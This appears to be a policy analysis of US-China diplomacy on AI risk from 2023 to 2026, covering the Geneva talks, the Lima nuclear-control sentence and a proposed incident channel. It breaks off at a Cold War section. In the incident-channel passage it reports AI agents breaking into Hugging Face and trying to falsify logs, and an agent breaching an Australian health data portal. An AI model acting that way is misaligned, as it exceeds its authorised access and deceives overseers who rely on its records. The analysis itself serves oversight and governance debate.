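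The two governments described even this agreement differently, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out at the time. In the American readout, the purpose of the talks was to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The vaguer Chinese statement listed AI among subjects for cooperation, next to counter-narcotics. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is two sentences long and mentions neither risk nor safety. Following their own leader's words, American officials could take the mandate as an instruction to discuss dangerous models, while Chinese officials could take it as permission to raise anything to do with AI, including American limits on chip sales.

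Agreements to restrict AI in autonomous weapons were among the expected results, according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year*, but the leaders announced none. They also did not create the scientific advisory group that Kissinger and Allison had proposed a month earlier. None of these accounts mentions a concession on AI in exchange for the meeting.

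### The unofficial talks

A former senior US official who took part in Track II talks told DefenseScoop that without them, AI probably would not have been one of the Woodside summit's seven deliverables (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). The official said the subject was so complicated that people in both governments had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. This account is hard to check, and participants have an obvious interest in believing it. The dates do fit, because the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019.

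The talks that DefenseScoop described covered military AI in some detail. The Chinese participants first wanted to agree on broad principles, and the Americans used role play to show why these would not be enough. In one exercise, one invented country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The first country says it never intended this and that the algorithm went wrong. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe such a claim between hostile militaries unless the country making it had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency.

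By about 2020 the group was writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides had meant different things by "autonomous weapon" and did not understand the difference until both had written down their definitions. The experts then moved on to standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents so that the other side could trust the findings. At one session a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected, he asked, possibly as a joke, whether that would mean one dead American.

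This group met in Thailand in the same week as the official talks in Geneva. Its American members met with Pentagon officials before they left and planned to report back. Another series of talks continued after Geneva. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), describes a video meeting in August 2024. CPIFA's president led the Chinese side, and the American co-chairs were Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers.

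Governments can disown whatever Track II talks produce. R. David Edelman, a participant in the Brookings talks, considers this an advantage because experts can try out ideas before either government has a position. Sullivan is more reserved, telling The Wire China in *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that such talks help each side understand the other's concerns but vary in how much they help make progress on a particular issue.

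### Geneva, May 2024

The official delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. The choice of leaders reflected an interest in concrete risks that the US government can manage directly, according to a Project Syndicate commentary. Washington leaves most AI rules to regulators of particular industries, but it has broad powers over national security.

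Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. He specialised in relations with the United States, while the two officials who led the American side specialised in technology.

Singer writes that, as a result, the two delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Four attendees gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the export controls.

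Singer's contrast between technical and foreign policy experts is slightly oversimplified. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and its internet regulator, according to both governments' lists of participants. Several agencies that make Chinese AI policy therefore took part, although the lists do not show how much their officials knew about advanced models.

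The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the meeting very differently in its account, translated by Geopolitechs. It called the exchange professional and constructive and did not mention runaway AI. The Chinese side said that AI should be "people-centred" and that the United Nations should take the lead in governing it, and it sternly objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and they reaffirmed what their leaders had decided near San Francisco. Chinese state media blamed Washington. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that US "hegemony" was undermining cooperation.

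The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), focused on both governments' complaints and noted that they had aired them separately the day after the talks.

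American participants disagree about why the Chinese showed so little interest in extreme risks. Sullivan thinks much of this lack of interest was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also said that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match the full range of human abilities, so losing control of it seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in AI this capable or ignorant of its risks. If Remler is right, a better technical briefing would have made little difference, because the Chinese already understood the danger and were bargaining.

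*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said both countries had set low expectations for their first AI talks, a meeting of mid-level officials. It suggested that later talks address human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced no significant results, but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

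### A second round without a date

The two governments did agree to meet again. After Sullivan's 14 hours of meetings in Beijing in late August 2024, both sides mentioned another round of AI talks. Sullivan said only that they had discussed "work towards" one. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) was slightly firmer, listing a second round "at an appropriate time" among the arrangements the two sides had agreed on.

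The planned talks did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither announcement explained what the two sides were waiting for, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The US election was then about ten weeks away, and Beijing had little reason to send a delegation to negotiate with officials who might soon leave office. The Geneva talks had also given neither side much reason to hurry.

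The calendar cannot be the whole explanation. China said in the same sentence of its readout that military commanders would hold a video call, and by mid-November the White House was welcoming contacts at that level. The military talks had an agreed purpose, avoiding accidents between the two countries' forces, but the AI delegations had still not agreed on one.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need for prudence with AI in the military field. China's official summary included the point about nuclear weapons too, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

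Sullivan has described how the sentence on nuclear weapons came about, but he hasn't named the people who negotiated it. He said in one account that the negotiation took a year, and in another that it took more than a year. The two summits were a year and a day apart, so American officials had probably raised the idea by the time of Woodside. In Lima he told reporters, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Sullivan and Wang are the obvious candidates for the main negotiators, since they met regularly and AI was on their agenda, but this is a guess because neither side's account of their August meeting mentions such a sentence.

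China resisted a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons for most of 2024. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the Americans were already urging China to join a declaration on the subject when the Geneva talks began. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a text from an international meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan later said that China resisted partly because it distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. He also said that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would make a difference between the Chinese and Russian positions visible.

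When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed Beijing's mind, Sullivan said to ask Beijing. China may have found a line in a readout easier to accept than the Seoul text. The line needed no signature, and Xi could offer it directly to Biden instead of joining a group of countries in supporting a document that Russia disliked.

The wording of the agreement was very probably ready before Biden and Xi sat down. Officials had negotiated for a year, and when a reporter in Lima said that they had obviously negotiated the statement in advance, Sullivan did not dispute it. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, instead writes that the two leaders "hashed out" the agreement in their 90-minute meeting. The leaders contributed their approval, and their meeting gave officials a deadline. For China, approval meant accepting some distance from Moscow. Biden gave up little, because a month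 earlier his administration had issued a memorandum that prohibited the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

### Did the mandate fail, or did it work slowly?

Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former US official who helped run an earlier state visit by Xi, blames poor preparation for the problems at the Geneva meeting. In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says that each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda. He wants officials to agree on an agenda and expectations before they meet again.

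The evidence supports Hass on the facts. China-US Focus (2024) describes months of preparation leading up to the commitment at Woodside, but it does not show that anyone agreed on an agenda in the six months afterwards.

Better preparation might not have produced a result, though it would have spared the Americans a surprise. Before the meeting, a US official said that policies to protect American technology were "not up for" negotiation (South China Morning Post, 2024). Washington therefore seems to have expected Beijing's main request and decided to refuse it. If officials had tried to write an agenda, they would have had to decide whether to include export controls. They could easily have spent the six months arguing about that and never met in Geneva.

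Only the leaders could have settled whether the talks would cover chips. Biden could have allowed his delegation to discuss them, or Xi could have told his to leave them aside for a day. Judging by the two readouts, neither did so at Woodside, and the disagreement remained unresolved. The vague mandate they gave their officials led to the poor preparation in Geneva.

The more generous interpretation is that the mandate worked, but slowly. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima agreement later that year. Speaking in Lima, Sullivan called the statement a foundation for the work on AI risk that the leaders had agreed to at Woodside.

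The Geneva meeting seems only weakly linked to the sentence on nuclear weapons. Negotiations over that sentence had probably started before the meeting, and neither government's account of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons. The subject had also changed. According to the American account, Biden and Xi had asked their officials to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Geneva round produced an exchange of views on those risks and a promise to meet again.

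Lima looks more like a small case of agreement first. Officials negotiated a narrow text for about a year, and the leaders then met to endorse it. Summits still mattered, because Woodside made AI a subject that officials could raise and Lima gave them a deadline. The narrow text produced a result after the broad mandate had led to only one bad meeting, but this comparison cannot show which order is better because the subjects were not equally hard. Export controls are a much harder subject than the nuclear sentence, which Sullivan himself called "the lowest of low hanging fruit".

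### What the sentence covers

Sullivan has since called the Lima text a joint statement. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting, so in form it is a pair of matching readouts. He also told reporters that the White House would present it as an agreement, but in the published text the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, and neither government took on a legal duty.

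The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has said publicly that a human must control that decision, and would embarrass itself by handing it to a machine. The Los Angeles Times describes the two sides as having agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond the text. The sentence does not forbid using AI to watch for incoming missiles, choose targets, carry orders or advise a president.

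Suppose an AI warning system reports that an attack is 95 percent certain and recommends an immediate launch. The leader has six minutes to decide and no other information, and approves the launch. The government has kept its commitment because a human made the decision, even though that decision rested almost entirely on the system's assessment. The text does not define control or specify how much time or independent evidence a person needs to exercise it.

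The commitment also includes no way to check compliance. Neither side has to describe its launch system, accept inspectors or report a change in procedure. Even if both governments wanted to check, they would find AI harder to observe than missiles, a problem Kissinger and Allison raised.

According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests that Washington and Beijing build on the Lima sentence by agreeing on red lines and more detailed ways of assessing the risks, and by bringing in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia. Unlike that sentence, the red lines would be a start on a technical agreement.

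### After the change of administration

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said. During the transition, he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue. He recalled that they took a much more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. By April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had described the talks' results as modest, and the Lima sentence as the most significant result.

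The Geneva delegations never met again, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk until after Trump and Xi agreed to revive them in May 2026. The sentence, which required no further meetings and no change in what either government was doing, has outlasted the channel. Sun still treated it as an existing consensus when he made his proposals that month.

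## Trump and Xi on AI, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. The meetings revived the official AI talks that had lapsed after Geneva, and produced a promise to build an incident channel. They may also have produced an understanding about military AI, though neither government has published one. Ministers worked on the channel in the days before a summit, but it is less clear how any military understanding came about.

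### Busan, October 2025

The first of the four meetings, in Busan, South Korea, was about trade. In September 2025 Washington had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A month later Beijing imposed broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended these measures under a trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. China also promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

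Officials had settled the trade terms in Kuala Lumpur before the leaders met in Busan. Beijing still names the truce after Kuala Lumpur, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) refers to extending the results of "the Kuala Lumpur consultation". In Busan, the leaders mentioned AI but gave nobody a mandate to negotiate on it. Geopolitechs describes the US government as lukewarm about AI safety talks in this period, when the real bargaining was over chips and computing power.

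The Busan meeting matters for AI mainly because it shows that Washington will trade away an export control. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries while China was restricting minerals that American factories needed. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that restricting rare earths wins more concessions than making promises about AI safety.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Trade teams from both countries had been discussing AI before the trip, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They had not settled who would take part in formal talks or what those talks would cover. Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI but left the details open, much as Biden and Xi had done near San Francisco.

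Bessent sounded more certain about the plan than Trump did. He told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. He then added, "we want to have some guardrails." Geopolitechs published both transcripts, which contain little guidance for American officials on what to offer China.

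Bessent's choice of subject made agreement easier. Fudan University points out that a protocol against terrorists and criminals steers the talks away from the two governments' military rivalry. But agreement is easier only while the protocol stays vague. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a firm commitment to keep such models from criminals would affect those companies first.

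The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) on 17 May. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue. Trump and Bessent had, however, more or less confirmed it in interviews.

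The omission fits a wider difference between the two accounts of the summit. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. A decision to hold talks was not much of a deal for Washington to advertise, but China considered it worth announcing in its own right because it wanted to show that the relationship was stable.

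### Four months without a meeting

In May, Bessent said the AI talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they had not begun by the middle of July. In late July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments were planning talks for September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They had not yet chosen the dates, place, participants or agenda. One source said China would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send.

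China reportedly wanted technical talks instead of political ones, while the United States had put its treasury secretary in charge. This reversed the positions at Geneva, where the Americans had wanted the technical discussion. Beijing may have decided that the Geneva meeting suffered because the wrong people attended. McGuire would suspect that China wanted access to American technology. The reporting came from anonymous sources and isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

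The talks after July were not especially technical, and China was represented by its trade negotiator, He Lifeng. Paul Triolo had told Quartz that at a first meeting the two sides might at least agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. The texts the two governments published in September contain no such definition.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, also expected little from Xi's visit. In a brief published on 9 September, it called the summit a "maintenance check" on the commitments made in Beijing and predicted few major announcements. It advised Trump to make China carry out what it had already promised and to avoid strategic concessions.

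Officials had a mandate from May onwards but did not hold formal talks on AI until the leaders were about to meet again. This delay counts against the view that what officials mainly lack is a mandate.

### New York, 19 to 20 September

Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before the summit. Most of the agenda was economic. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says in a single sentence that the two teams also held dialogues on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting incidents. CNA reports that the proposal for a "notification mechanism" came from Washington.

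Ministers had discussed the channel before Trump and Xi did, which makes it a case of agreement first. But they had only three days between the Sunday session and the start of Xi's visit on Wednesday, whereas the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima took about a year. Three days is long enough to agree that a channel should exist, but probably too short to agree on what would trigger its use, particularly for ministers who were also negotiating tariffs.

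### Washington, 23 to 25 September

Trump lowered expectations before Xi arrived. "Super Intelligence (SI) will be a big topic of discussion," he wrote, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." He claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said in his speech at the White House welcome that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In their talks on 24 September, he told Trump that they could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

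Both governments then published lists of results, and this time the White House included AI. The table shows the White House's wording, as The Korea Times quotes it, beside the Chinese text that Xinhua released.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
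| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to set up |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | Absent |

The two texts match far better than the readouts from Woodside did, probably because officials had compared drafts. The two sides still differed on terminology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI, but in a separate statement, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to call the technology AI. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that the White House reported an agreement between the leaders that Beijing would not confirm.

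The Chinese text also treats trade and AI differently. On trade, the leaders credit their economic teams and order that the results be carried out, but on AI they credit no team and give no instruction beyond the date of the next round. Both governments call that round the "next" one, which suggests that they count an earlier meeting as the first. That earlier meeting could be the one in New York or even the one in Geneva, since Chinese commentators describe the dialogue as a continuation of the channel that Biden and Xi created.

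Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about AI at length, but then said they had not spent much time on it, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

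Those remarks leave American officials with a narrow mandate. They can discuss risks, but a detailed exchange about how American laboratories test their models might count as opening up. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing was more hopeful, telling CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries outlast personal diplomacy.

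### A channel without a threshold

Some people have likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But as Berkowitz reported, neither government has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The White House announcement gives no start date, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Neither side has publicly named an office or any staff to run the channel.

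Two incidents suggest that a channel is needed. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese website but damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

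Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that wants to avoid a misunderstanding has a reason to report an accident but not its own attack, so the channel would mostly carry accusations after an attack. Sisson also said that any incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

Triolo also argued that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The company's engineers notice first, but nothing requires them to tell the US government. If they don't, American officials have nothing to send through the channel, and Beijing hears about the intrusion from the hospital. Chinese officials may well take it for an attack, which is the mistake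 the channel is supposed to prevent.

Even with good reporting rules, a useful warning might reveal how the agent escaped and which weakness it exploited. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information. McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

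American and Chinese specialists want some of the same things next. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李豔 (Li Yan) suggested that the two countries set up risk warnings and incident notification and draw red lines around the most dangerous behaviour. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. The article does not propose a threshold either.

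### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

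According to the readout China published afterwards, the leaders promised an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi was quoted as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

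Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety. But on the day he met Xi, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The statements are compatible if he meant that Washington and Beijing should settle matters between themselves, though he did not explain what they would settle.

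The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. The second is much narrower because it covers only the launch of major operations.

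Suppose a commander approves an operation, and an AI system then chooses 200 targets and fires on them without further human approval. This would satisfy Bessent's second version, because a human took part in launching the operation, but break the first, because nobody took part in the 200 decisions that followed. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has said what makes an operation "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November.

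The Chinese readout does not settle the matter, because its line about human control does not mention the armed forces and is broad enough to cover a company's customer service software as well as a missile. Xi had already said much the same at the White House in September, so he could have repeated it in Shenzhen without agreeing to anything new. Bessent's account could still be accurate. He had said beforehand that human judgement would be on the agenda, and the leaders may have discussed weapons in a part of the conversation that China left out.

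If Bessent is right, the understanding goes much further than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But neither government has published it, although both published the Lima sentence. By the end of November neither side had issued any rules to go with it. The two governments could write it down in the promised action plan, or in the memorandum on military crisis communication that, according to the Chinese text of September, the two armed forces would sign "as soon as possible".

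Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the missing definitions matter because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody has specified which decisions humans must make. Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Developing those scenarios is work for military specialists, and a finance minister's description of a conversation cannot replace it.

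### The November exchange, and Miami

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. Bessent said that month that the AI talks had begun at Trump's direction, but he may have been referring to the discussions in New York. No public account gives a date, a list of delegates or a result for a separate session on AI in Shenzhen.

The governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the American phrase "next exchange" meant the Trump-Xi meeting, in which case both sides kept their promise. Experts who had hoped for more told VOA that officials could show they were serious by exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and risk assessments, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

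China's commerce ministry announced the Board of Trade's video meeting in November. Since the government publicised a video call about tariffs, it would probably also publicise a successful AI session, though it might prefer to keep a discussion of security incidents quiet. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said that Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to.

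The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December Trump told reporters only that China would have some kind of representation there, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026). But Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported the next day that he had told Fox News Xi would come and the two would meet. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for Miami. Trade will take up some of the leaders' time, because the truce they extended by two months in September expires on 10 January.

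### Chips alongside the talks

The United States kept changing its export controls during the AI talks. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. The H200 is powerful but no longer Nvidia's best chip. According to Fudan University, Nvidia had delivered none by late May. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Beijing feared that somebody might tamper with them there.

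It is unclear how much the leaders themselves discussed chips. Greer said in Beijing that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the issue had not come up, then said it had. In Shenzhen, the issue was absent from Trump's opening remarks and the Chinese readout.

The timing of the November chip rule made this silence more striking. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. On 18 November Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader, and the rule took effect on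 the day they held their talks.

Neither government publicly made export controls a precondition for any of these meetings. Beijing wanted looser controls and could have cancelled Shenzhen in protest, but it did not. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggested to The Straits Times that Chinese officials saw divisions within the administration as the cause of the new controls and Trump as their best hope of stopping more. If so, Beijing had little to gain by refusing to meet him.

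The summit may have led the United States to show China some restraint that China had not demanded. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to US media reports that CNA cites. Asked about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He said this the day the Commerce Department published its rule, so the restraint had limits. The restraint was still a little like a concession for the sake of the meeting, and the United States asked for nothing on AI safety in return.

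There is no sign of a "chips for safety" trade either. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", then defended the new limits on remote access. Keeping chips separate from safety helped the 2026 talks avoid the argument over export controls that had dominated Geneva. But Chinese analysts see the two issues as connected. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

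The separation will also get harder to maintain. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, as a "pretty big red line". Trump cannot promise that the new Congress won't pass it. Because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI, either could retaliate in one set of talks for what happened in the other.

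### What the leaders added

The summits' clearest result was the dialogue itself. Official AI talks had been dormant for sixteen months under Trump when he and Xi agreed to revive them in May. Their trade teams had already been discussing AI, so officials could talk informally without a summit. They were much less likely to open a formal dialogue without one while the White House showed so little interest.

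The summits also gave officials a deadline. The May mandate produced no formal talks for four months, and then ministers discussed the incident channel on the last weekend before Xi's visit. They could have agreed on the channel without a summit, since it so far has no binding text and has changed neither country's laws. The leaders probably added permission to be seen cooperating with a rival, the "top-cover" that Kimmel describes.

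Leaders were hardest to replace on military AI. Trump and Xi head their countries' armed forces, while Bessent and He Lifeng command no troops. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep humans involved in major operations, trade ministers could not have made that agreement for them. Officials now have to turn it into instructions a commander could follow, and they have no agreed wording to start from.

Chinese views of the summits differ as well. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that diplomacy between heads of state was "irreplaceable". Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but told The Straits Times that summits were unlikely to change the substance of the relationship.

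The trade talks suggest that leaders meeting too soon does not fully explain the missing AI details. Trade officials had far more time, experience and political support than the people working on AI. They also had a board, an agreed amount of tariff cuts and two summits to speed their work. Yet the tariff cuts still had no start date after Shenzhen.

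## Eisenhower and Kennedy with the Soviet leaders, 1953 to 1961

The early Cold War offers more evidence about preconditions than the AI talks, in which neither government is publicly known to have set one. In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower asked the new Soviet leaders to prove their sincerity with deeds, and for most of his presidency he attached conditions to a summit. He eventually met Soviet leaders in Geneva in 1955, at Camp David in 1959 and in Paris in 1960. His successor, John F. Kennedy, met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961.

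### Deeds first or a meeting first

After Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, his successors began talking about peaceful coexistence with the West. Eisenhower (1953) replied in *The Chance for Peace*, a speech to American newspaper editors, that he cared nothing for "mere rhetoric". He named two Soviet deeds that would each impress him: signing a treaty to end the occupation of Austria, and releasing the thousands of prisoners still held from the Second World War. He called an armistice in Korea the first great step and asked whether Moscow would let the countries of Eastern Europe choose their own governments.

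Eisenhower did not offer a summit in return. At this stage he treated the deeds as a test of sincerity, and he did not say how many would be enough. The Korean armistice came in July 1953, but no summit followed for two years.

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wanted the leaders to meet before negotiating an agreement. On 11 May 1953 he told the House of Commons that the leading powers should hold a conference "on the highest level" without long delay (Hansard, 1953). He wanted few people, a good deal of privacy and no rigid agenda, and he did not want experts leading the talks into "mazes and jungles of technical details". He admitted that the leaders might agree on nothing firm, but said that at worst they would know each other better.

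Churchill also wanted an Austrian treaty, as one of several small settlements worth having for their own sake. He thought it would be hard in practice to trade deed for deed, because the Soviets' gestures so far had been to stop doing unpleasant things that Britain had never done to them, and it was difficult to find anything to give in return. Philip Noel-Baker, who spoke next for the Labour opposition, welcomed the conference but wanted ministers to take over the negotiations afterwards.

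Eisenhower turned down Churchill's proposal for a summit, only partly because of Soviet behaviour. The fullest account is in the U.S. Department of State's *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective, 1955-1967*, a once-secret 1983 study by two of the department's historians, David Baehler and Ronald Landa. Six Western European countries had signed a treaty that would bring West German troops into a common defence system, but their parliaments had not yet ratified it. Eisenhower's diplomats feared that a summit would look like a move towards an alternative to the treaty and make ratification less likely. Baehler found only one person in the government, the presidential assistant C. D. Jackson, who argued for a meeting in 1953.

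The Soviet leaders could not have known from the speech that West German rearmament was an obstacle to a meeting. If they had signed an Austrian treaty in the summer of 1953, Eisenhower might well have found another reason to wait.

### The Austrian State Treaty

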